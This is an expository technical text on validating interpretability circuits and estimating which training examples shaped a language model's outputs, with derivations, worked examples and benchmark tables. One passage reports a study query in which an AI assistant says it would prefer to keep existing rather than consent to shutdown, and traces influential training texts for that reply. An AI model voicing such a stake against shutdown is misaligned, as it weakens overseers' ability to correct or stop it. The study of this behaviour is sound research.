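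A circuit can be tested by comparing its performance, or the effect of removing it, with that of random circuits of the same size. Each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. On the indirect object task in *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the circuit's edges lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting as many random edges left it at 0.98. But in an experiment in Seth and colleagues' *CircuitKIT*, where 70% of a model was frozen to protect its coherence, using a circuit to choose the unfrozen part worked no better than choosing it at random.

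Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a weak test if the circuit was chosen by searching many candidates, because a long enough search will find one that looks good by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore repeats the whole selection procedure after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples, and checks whether the original result still stands out from the results with swapped labels.

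Because no replacement value is neutral, researchers should report results for at least mean ablation and replacement with values from another prompt. They should also state whether the test kept whole components or only the listed edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues' edges for particular word bands had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band when the replacement values came from other prompts. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. Without these extra tests, it might have been mistaken for weak specialisation. However, zero and mean ablation also left the larger models' shared circuits barely working, which makes a small advantage harder to detect.

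**Unseen prompts.** The discovery method should never use the prompts reserved for the final score. For the indirect object task, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark goes further and has a private test with names and objects absent from the public data. Looking for prompts on which the circuit fails also helps, because a good average score can hide these failures. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that found the published indirect object circuit failing systematically on some ordinary inputs.

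The researcher should predict an experiment's result before running it, and choose an experiment whose result would depend on which of the rival circuits is real. The lookup table in the cross-layer transcoder and the true two-step circuit give the same answer on every valid input, so testing more valid inputs can't distinguish them. Removing the second-layer neuron can, because the answer would stay the same only if the lookup table were the real mechanism.

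## Estimating which training examples mattered

Even a well-tested circuit describes only how the finished model computes an answer, not why training produced that circuit or which examples would have had to be missing for the model to stick with helium. Training-data attribution addresses these questions by scoring each training example by its contribution to a chosen output or behaviour, called the query.

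### The leave-one-out effect

Suppose developers train a model on N examples and measure its loss on the query. They then train it again without example z and measure the loss again. The leave-one-out effect of z is

loss when trained without z − loss when trained on everything

A positive effect means the example helped, because the model does worse on the query without it.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which takes another training run for every example. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a corpus of 365 million passages. Testing each passage by retraining would have meant pretraining their 8-billion-parameter model 365 million times. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that these leave-one-out effects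 are also very sensitive to chance differences between training runs, and that they can miss the combined effect of several examples, such as ten documents that all state the same fact.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative, which measures how the trained weights θ change when example z gets a small extra weight ε in the training loss. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Below, J is the average loss over all the training data and L(z, θ) is the loss on z.

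1. The trained weights minimise J(θ) + εL(z, θ), so the gradient there is zero: ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
2. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J. Therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
3. Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε = −1/N. The weights then change by about (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
4. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss f gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

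Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient of L measures how sensitive the training example's loss is to each weight. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient of f then measures how much that change affects the query.

Step 1 requires training to have converged, since otherwise the gradient isn't zero. Step 2 requires positive curvature in every direction, so that H has an inverse and the minimum shifts smoothly. The last two steps require the effect of removing one example to be small enough that a linear approximation is accurate enough.

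### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 3. The second derivative of the average loss, H, is 1, and the gradient for example z is θ − z.

For the 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula estimates that removing the 6 changes θ by ⅓ × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

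Now let the query be the number 2. Its loss is 0.5 at θ = 3 and 0.125 at θ = 1.5, so removing the 6 lowers it by 0.375. The gradient of the query's loss at θ = 3 is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 1 × 1 = 1. A fall that large is impossible, because the loss started at 0.5 and can't be negative.

Two errors produce the gap. H includes the curvature that the 6 contributed, which is a third of the total. Removing the 6 removes that curvature too, so θ moves by 1.5 rather than the 1 that the formula gives. The larger error is in the query's loss. The formula treats the loss as a straight line with the slope it has at θ = 3, but the loss is a curve that reaches its lowest point at θ = 2 and then rises again.

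| Example removed | θ estimated | θ after retraining | Change in query loss, estimated | Change in query loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.00 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.50 | +0.33 | +0.63 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

The estimated sizes are inaccurate, but the signs and the order are right, and the order is often enough to find influential examples. The most helpful example is the 1, even though the 2 is identical to the query, because the model's guess of θ = 3 is too high and the 1 pulls it down more than the 2 does.

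The estimate improves quickly with more data. If the training set contains 1,000 copies of each number, removing a single 6 lowers the query's loss by 0.0009998, and the formula gives 0.0010000. But removing all 1,000 sixes lowers the loss by 0.375, while the estimates add up to 1.0, which is the same gap as before. Adding up scores to predict the effect of removing a large group is therefore risky even when each score is nearly perfect.

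### What goes wrong in neural networks

Language models violate the first two assumptions. As Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, developers usually stop training before it converges, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The loss then has no curvature in some directions, so H has no inverse, and it may have negative curvature in others.

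The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and λ is a damping constant that adds a little positive curvature in every direction. In the three-number example, a damping of 0.5 would reduce the estimated movement of θ from 1 to 0.67.

The repair also changes what the formula estimates, from the effect of a full retraining to how the final weights would shift if the example counted slightly more in the training loss, with penalties for changing the model's other predictions and for moving far from the current weights. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against this local quantity, called the proximal Bregman response function, and left open how well it captures what happens in training.

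### Gradient similarity and TracIn

For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. The crudest workaround is to replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product between the query's gradient and each training example's gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also lowers the loss on the query.

TracIn applies the same idea along the training run. A step on example z with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L(z, θ), so it lowers the query's loss by about η∇f(θ)·∇L(z, θ). In practice, TracIn adds this up over a few saved checkpoints:

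TracIn(z) = Σ_t η_t ∇f(θ_t)·∇L(z, θ_t)

The sum can include effects that don't show up at a single checkpoint. Suppose training of the three-number model starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. A step on the 6 moves θ to 0.6 and lowers the query's loss from 2 to 0.98, and TracIn credits the 6 with 0.1 × (−2) × (−6) = 1.2. At θ = 3, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.3, because a step on the 6 now raises the query's loss. A method that uses only the final weights would measure this harm but miss the earlier benefit.

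### EK-FAC

K-FAC simplifies the curvature matrix by treating layers as independent and assuming that, within each layer, the inputs vary independently of the gradients at the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces this block with two matrices of a million entries each, which are easy to invert. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately, which adds a million numbers for this layer.

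Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the MLP weights. In smaller tests, its estimates matched the local quantity described above about as well as those of an iterative method that was orders of magnitude slower, and better than plain gradient dot products did. In an 810-million-parameter model, the training examples ranked highest by dot product had no noticeable connection to the query.

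### Compressed gradients

Applying EK-FAC to a new query takes little compute, but each training gradient is as large as the model, so researchers usually recompute the gradients instead of storing them. Random projection makes storage practical by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, which makes the gradients much shorter while roughly preserving the dot products between them.

TRAK combines gradient projection with a linear approximation of the model around its trained weights, estimates the curvature from the projected gradients, and averages the scores over several trained models. LoGra does the projection more efficiently by compressing the rows and columns of each layer's gradient matrix separately, for example from 4,096 × 4,096 to 64 × 64, so it doesn't need one enormous projection matrix.

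TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, adds several corrections. For each text z it computes

g(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z) / √V]

and the score is the cosine similarity between g(query) and g(z). Dividing by √V, which comes from the optimiser's own records, stops weights with habitually large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection to 65,536 numbers. R plays the part of the Hessian and weakens directions that many gradients share. Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from the queries themselves, so that it also weakens whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.

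### Unrolling the training run

All of these methods use only one or a few checkpoints from the training run. MAGIC instead differentiates through the whole run. It gives each training example a weight in the training loss, then works backwards through every update to compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each weight. This requires training the model with software that can replay the run exactly. SOURCE approximates the calculation with less computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

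Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times on altered training sets. They added up each method's scores to predict the results of retraining, then correlated those predictions with the measured results for 50 test passages.

| Method | Approximation | Rank correlation with retraining |
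|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Run divided into segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint, simplified curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC outperforms the other methods by a wide margin, but it still uses a derivative to make a straight-line estimate. Applied to the three-number model after full convergence, it would also predict a fall of 1.0. It presumably does well on GPT-2 because the measured changes were small enough for a straight line to fit.

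Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. The developers of Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so investigators can use MAGIC and SOURCE to attribute these models' behaviour only to fine-tuning they run themselves. MAGIC is also better suited to a single query, or one average over many queries, than to thousands of separate queries.

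A newer method, AdamW-influence, follows the training run and models the AdamW optimiser's memory of past gradients. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed GPT-2's training with one sequence left out at a time to measure each sequence's effect. AdamW-influence's estimates had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, and took less time to compute.

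### Retraining on subsets

Datamodels rely on actual retraining, but use each training run to help score many examples. The investigator trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from which examples each subset contained, and the coefficient for an example is its score. This method requires no gradients and no assumptions about convergence, but it does assume that the contributions of examples are additive. It also needs too many training runs to be used for pretraining a large model. TRAK was designed as a substitute that needs less computation, and according to Barez and colleagues it reaches comparable quality.

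### Searching without gradients

The cheapest methods compare texts. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a common version, a word that occurs in n of C documents has the weight

log[(C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1]

In a corpus of a million documents, BM25 gives a word found in 100 of them a weight of 9.2, and a word found in half of them a weight of 0.7. It does not use the language model, so it returns the same documents whichever model gave the answer.

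Hidden-state similarity runs the query and each training text through the model and compares their activations, usually by cosine similarity. This takes one forward pass per text and no gradients, but a model can have similar activations for two texts even if training on one didn't affect its behaviour on the other. On GPT-2, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that these scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the results of retraining on subsets of the training data, compared with 0.31 for LoGra.

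OLMoTrace looks for exact matches between a model's output and its training data. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, OLMoTrace can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. Starting from each word of the output, it finds the longest stretch that occurs verbatim in the training data, then discards any stretch contained in a longer match. A match is good evidence that the model was trained on the text, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without it. Nor can it explain an answer assembled from several sources. A one-letter answer like "(B)" is too short to match usefully.

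Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar on 5,415 factual prompts, searching the full pretraining corpus. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank for the first such passage retrieved, was 0.687, compared with 0.338 for TrackStar. However, the passages TrackStar retrieved did more to make the model produce the fact, as measured by the tail-patch score. This score is the increase in the probability of the answer after the finished model is trained for one more step on a retrieved passage. TrackStar scored 2.11% and BM25 0.83%.

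The second result comes from one extra training step on a finished model, which isn't the same as removing a passage from training, so it doesn't establish which passages taught the model the fact. But it is consistent with the three-number example, where the training example identical to the query was not the most influential.

In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) tested several methods on two smaller searches with Pythia-1B. The first was for 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 conversations, and the second was for examples that state a given fact, among 5,473 candidates. The toxicity score is the area under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing would give less than 0.01. The fact score is the share of relevant examples in the top 50.

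| Method | Toxicity | Time | Facts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.29 | – | 0.35 | – |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.40 | 230 s | 0.38 | 67 s |
| Gradient similarity | 0.63 | 1,373 s | 0.49 | 889 s |
| LESS (gradients of a small LoRA adapter) | 0.66 | 4,801 s | 0.50 | 2,607 s |
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 126 s | 0.46 | 7 s |

Gradient methods beat BM25 at finding facts here, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. The small pool is probably part of the reason. In Chang and colleagues' tests, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with only 300 distractors per query, but 0.001 in a search of 19.6 million sentences.

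Influcoder is a small text encoder that Kachler and colleagues trained to imitate gradient-based rankings. Once trained, it only has to embed each text and compare the embeddings. The times leave out its set-up, which took another 247 and 462 seconds. Influcoder's performance drops sharply on kinds of data it was not trained on.

### Choosing the query

Gradient methods need the query to be a differentiable number. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. For the helium question, the natural starting point would be the log-probability of "(B)", or the difference between it and the log-probability of "(D)". This choice can change which training examples rank highest. To study a general tendency, an investigator can average the gradients of many such prompts into one query. Some newer work uses the strength of an internal feature instead of a log-probability.

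A behaviour such as flattery has no single correct completion, so Quirke and colleagues sample several responses to the same prompt and have a language model score how strongly each shows the behaviour. They then compute a reinforcement learning loss that favours the high-scoring responses, and use its gradient as the query. Any scoring errors carry over into the attribution.

### Documents, passages or tokens

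Researchers also have to choose how much text counts as one training example. Grosse and colleagues scored sequences of 512 tokens, Chang and colleagues scored passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and Sindlinger and colleagues scored single sentences. Gradients are summed over all the tokens in a passage, so in a long passage the other sentences can obscure the contribution of the relevant one, and a passage that repeats something loosely related can get a high total score.

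Scoring tokens separately shows which part of a passage mattered. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score every token in 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data for its effect on a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The scores need careful interpretation because the gradient at one token also depends on the tokens around it. Grosse and colleagues also note that the high-scoring token is usually the one before the word being learned, because the weight update happens at the position where the model makes its prediction.

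### Normalising and choosing a checkpoint

Long or unusual texts tend to have large gradients, which makes them look influential for every query. Scaling each gradient to length 1 removes this advantage. When Chang and colleagues searched the full corpus, this scaling raised the tail-patch score from 0.04% to 1.95%. Adding the matrix R raised it only slightly further, to 2.11%.

A normalised score no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. It favours examples whose effect on the query is large relative to the size of their gradient, and so ignores how much they change the weights overall. In the three-number example, normalising would give the 1 and the 2 the same score. This trade-off is reasonable for finding relevant examples to read, but less so for predicting the effect of deleting them.

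Most large studies use the final checkpoint, often because it is the only one available. By then, the model may have learned a common fact so well that passages about it produce almost no gradient. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason fewer of the top passages state a fact when it is very common.

### Searching a large corpus

Computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. One shortcut is to compute gradients only for sequences found by a word search. Grosse and colleagues did this with the 10,000 best matches for each query, but warn that it biases the results. The search misses any text that influenced the model through its meaning alone, so this method can't show whether such texts exist.

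Their alternative was to score many queries at once. Each training gradient is the same whatever the query, so they computed it once, used it for all the queries and discarded it. Every query gradient had to be held in memory, so they compressed these gradients, which introduced little error. They scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, which was still only part of the corpus. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that scanning about 5 million would usually find as many highly influential sequences as the word search had.

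Chang and colleagues stored compressed gradients for the whole corpus. They could reuse this index for any number of queries, but it took up 87 terabytes.

### What it costs in 2026

Methods that store gradients spend most of their query time reading them from disk. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, loading took 96% of LoGra's query time. Their method, LoRIF, approximates each layer's compressed gradient as the product of two short vectors, so a 64 × 64 matrix needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The saved space can be used to compress the gradients less before this step. The table gives storage, the time to answer 1,000 queries about fine-tuning data, and the tail-patch score.

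| Model | Method | Storage | Time | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Hidden-state similarity | 17 GiB | 7 s | 0.14% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, small | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, large | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

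These times exclude building the index, which requires computing a gradient for every training example, so an index saves time overall only if there are many queries. On GPT-2, EK-FAC needed only 2.1 GiB and had the highest correlation with retraining in Li and colleagues' comparison, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries because it recomputed every training gradient instead of storing them.

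The largest model a library can handle depends heavily on the method. On one machine with eight A100 graphics cards, Quirke and colleagues' library Bergson could run gradient dot products on a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC on only a 14-billion-parameter one. For MAGIC, Bergson can save either disk space or computation. With N training steps, the first option's disk use grows with log N and its computation with N log N, while the second option's disk use grows with √N and its computation with N.

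Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, ran gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs. It was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, partly because it doesn't always write gradients out in full. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of products between the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Storing the inputs and output gradients separately takes less space when the text is short (under 2,048 tokens for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs). The comparison somewhat favours dattri-LLM, because it used compressed curvature for K-FAC and EK-FAC and some competing libraries did not.

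### What influential examples looked like in large models

Grosse and colleagues gave the first detailed account of which training sequences influence a language model's output, using models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In their best-known query, a user asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared phrases with this reply but were unrelated to its meaning. One concerned an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks the crew why they can't stay, and another top sequence described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In larger models, training text in one language also had more influence on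 output in another.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was concentrated, though not in a handful of texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no sequence would have multiplied the probability of the completion by more than about 2.7, and very few came close. They conclude that the model had not simply memorised its answers from a few sources.

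They also found that, oddly, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that names George Washington before his office should therefore have very little influence.

The scores came from pretrained models smaller than the assistant that wrote some of the replies. They can suggest where the material for a reply came from, but not why fine-tuning led the assistant to use it.

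Later studies of factual questions found that the top examples often don't contain the answer. In a 2025 study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The 500 most influential documents included any that supported the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues argue that models draw on procedural knowledge from pretraining when they reason.

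Chang and colleagues found that, for moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and about as many others mentioned at least part of one of the names involved. The passages in this second group may teach the model which kind of answer is likely. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, for instance, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. The remaining passages were irrelevant or just repeated the answer many times.

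The same method can help investigate errors. Of 1,592 questions the model got wrong, 28.5% had a top passage that supported its answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the dataset's answer was "comedian". For the remaining errors, most of the top passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and other partial clues.

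## Testing training-data attributions

Every attribution method returns a ranked list, whether or not the examples at the top had any effect on the model. Nobody knows the correct list for a real pretraining corpus. Researchers therefore test these methods by retraining models on altered data, searching for documents whose effect they already know, or using the scores for a practical task.

### Retraining without the top examples

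The most direct test is to delete the k highest-scoring examples, retrain, and measure how much worse the model does on the query. Deleting k random examples and retraining gives a baseline. A much larger drop in performance than the baseline is good evidence that the deleted group mattered, though it doesn't show which examples in it were responsible.

The test takes a lot of compute because each combination of query and method has its own top k examples and needs a separate retraining run. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ran it for only four queries, deleting up to 100 examples (about 0.6% of the training set). Its main results use the tail-patch approach, which takes less compute.

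### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) spreads the cost of retraining over many queries. The researcher draws M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains R models on each with different random seeds. For a query q, the score is

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation over j = 1, …, M between Σ_{z in S_j} τ(z, q) and (1/R) Σ_r f_q(S_j, r)

Here τ(z, q) is the attribution score of example z for query q, S_j is the j-th subset, and f_q(S_j, r) is the output on the query after training on S_j with seed r. The sum of the scores in a subset predicts the output, and the Spearman correlation compares the ranking of the predictions with that of the results. The same MR models can be used for every query and attribution method. For example, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) averages the correlation over up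 to 2,000 queries.

The three-number model from the previous section shows what the score measures. Its training data were 1, 2 and 6, the query was the number 2, and the influence function gave the examples scores of 0.67, 0.33 and −1.00. There are three subsets of two numbers:

| Subset | Sum of scores | θ after retraining | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 6 | −0.33 | 3.5 | 1.13 |
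| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | 4.0 | 2.00 |

A higher sum should mean a lower loss, and the order is exactly right. The LDS is therefore 1 when the output is the negative of the loss, even though the influence function's estimates of the effect sizes are wrong. A high LDS thus supports claims about which data matter more, but not about how much they matter.

### Random differences between training runs

Even a perfect attribution method can get a low LDS, because two models trained on the same subset with different seeds give different outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this lowers the score. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, averaging R runs gives

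measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

They estimated λ for three models. The last two columns give the highest correlation that the formula then allows on a typical query.

| Model and data | λ | Limit with 1 run per subset | Limit with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, image classification | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

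So scores from papers with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by measuring the variance between runs and subtracting its contribution. With two runs per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. The correction doesn't make the effect of a single example much easier to measure, because removing one example usually changes the output far less than removing a large part of the data, while the noise stays about the same.

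### Effects of groups

The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples add up. *Daunce* (2025) explicitly defines the influence of a subset as the sum of its members' scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models of the data can give every example the same individual score and still predict different joint effects for groups of examples. A test that uses only the individual scores can't distinguish between two such models.

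Suppose ten documents state a fact and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. A random half of the training data leaves out all ten about once in 1,024 draws. With 100 such subsets, there is a 91% chance that every subset includes at least one of the ten, so the LDS will probably contain no information about where the model learned the fact. Deleting the top examples can mislead too. A method might rank five of the ten documents highest, but if those five were deleted, the model would still learn the fact from the other five.

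### Finding documents that should matter

Another test takes less compute because it requires no retraining. Researchers label the documents that should have taught the model something and count how many appear near the top of the ranking. This assumes that a document stating a fact helped the model learn it, which may not be true. Word overlap can also make the test too easy, since BM25 will find any document that repeats the query.

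Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, combine this kind of test with tests of practical usefulness. Their benchmark has three tasks:

- **Choosing training data.** The method selects web text or fine-tuning examples, and the benchmark trains a model on the selection. For pretraining, this means only 200 more steps from an existing checkpoint, followed by seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.
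- **Filtering unsafe data.** The method looks for fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses.
- **Tracing facts.** The method looks for the training examples that support a fact. One version paraphrases the text to break the word overlap.

No method did best on all three tasks, and simple baselines sometimes matched or beat attribution methods. In the filtering task, adding refusals substantially lowered the attribution methods' performance, probably because refusals share most of their wording and subject with unsafe examples.

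A method can be useful for these tasks without its attributions being correct. An ordinary classifier, for example, could filter out toxic text well without any information about the model's training, but its scores wouldn't explain why a particular model became toxic.

### Removing a pattern from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues remove a grammatical pattern or a fact from the corpus and train a second model on the rest, so that they don't rely on labels alone. They keep only the questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, then test whether attribution on the full model finds the removed sentences. The models use the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

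Each grammar question is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers subtract a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. This should cancel out what the two versions share, such as their subject matter. They searched a sample of 5 million sentences. For the largest model, the table shows the average share of each question's ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the removed pattern.

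| Pattern | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Questions kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
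| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on every pattern. BM25 found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time, which is unsurprising because the two versions of the question differ only in that word. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on "Which girls ran?" and worse on the other two patterns.

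Facts were harder to attribute. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact (such as Paris and France) for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for the model trained on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than the best influence method, partly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after subtraction BM25 ranks any sentence about France as highly as one that also mentions Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

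Removing a fact was also much harder than removing a grammatical pattern. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned either half. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points in the Common Corpus model and 3.2 in the Wikipedia model. The full Common Corpus model gave correct answers for 113 of the facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model still did so for 61 of them, which left 52 for the test. For Wikipedia, 261 of 659 were left for the test. The filtered models may have produced some correct answers from general patterns, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed.

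Some of the 52 facts may also be due to chance. The filtered Common Corpus model learned 30 facts that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting a name such as Warsaw stops it from competing with the right answer to other questions. But they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order for each, so ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the difference in both directions.

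In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. For the reflexives, many of the other sentences the methods found were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

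The test counts all of these as misses, though some may have helped the model learn. Finding out would require deleting them and retraining the model again. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues (2026) that did this for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences outside the target pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, so at least some sentences outside a pattern help the model learn it.

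An investigator who wants to explain an ordinary answer may not have a matching wrong version to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for the facts and two of the four patterns, but much worse results for "anymore" and the reflexives.

### Invented facts and diluted scores

When researchers invent a fact, the documents they write are its only source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this principle in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* to build a benchmark called CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They then changed one property of the dataset at a time.

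Recall is the share of the N documents teaching a fact that appear in a method's top N results. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per function to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Adding documents that imitated the wording of the question but described other functions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the invented function names and the rules' distinctive words occur in both the questions and the right documents.

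Even a correct leave-one-out method would show part of this decline. When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one hardly matters, so all 50 should have small scores. But they should still rank above documents unrelated to the fact, and mostly they didn't.

Yu and colleagues traced the problem to individual tokens. Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the others can outweigh them in the document's average, an effect the researchers call dilution.

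The training loss makes dilution worse. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the value of a function a probability of 0.99 and an incidental word a probability of 0.20. Cross-entropy multiplies the log-odds gradient by 0.01 for the value and by 0.80 for the incidental word. Because the model has learned the fact, the token that states it contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Repetition presumably makes this worse by making the model more confident.

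The remedy is to use the log-odds gradient for each token and to average only the highest token scores in each document. Neither change requires a new attribution method. The table gives the recall of plain gradient dot products on the function task, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included.

| | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

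Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The sorting rules were still harder than the functions and worked best with more than ten tokens. In practice, an investigator has no known answers to use in choosing that number.

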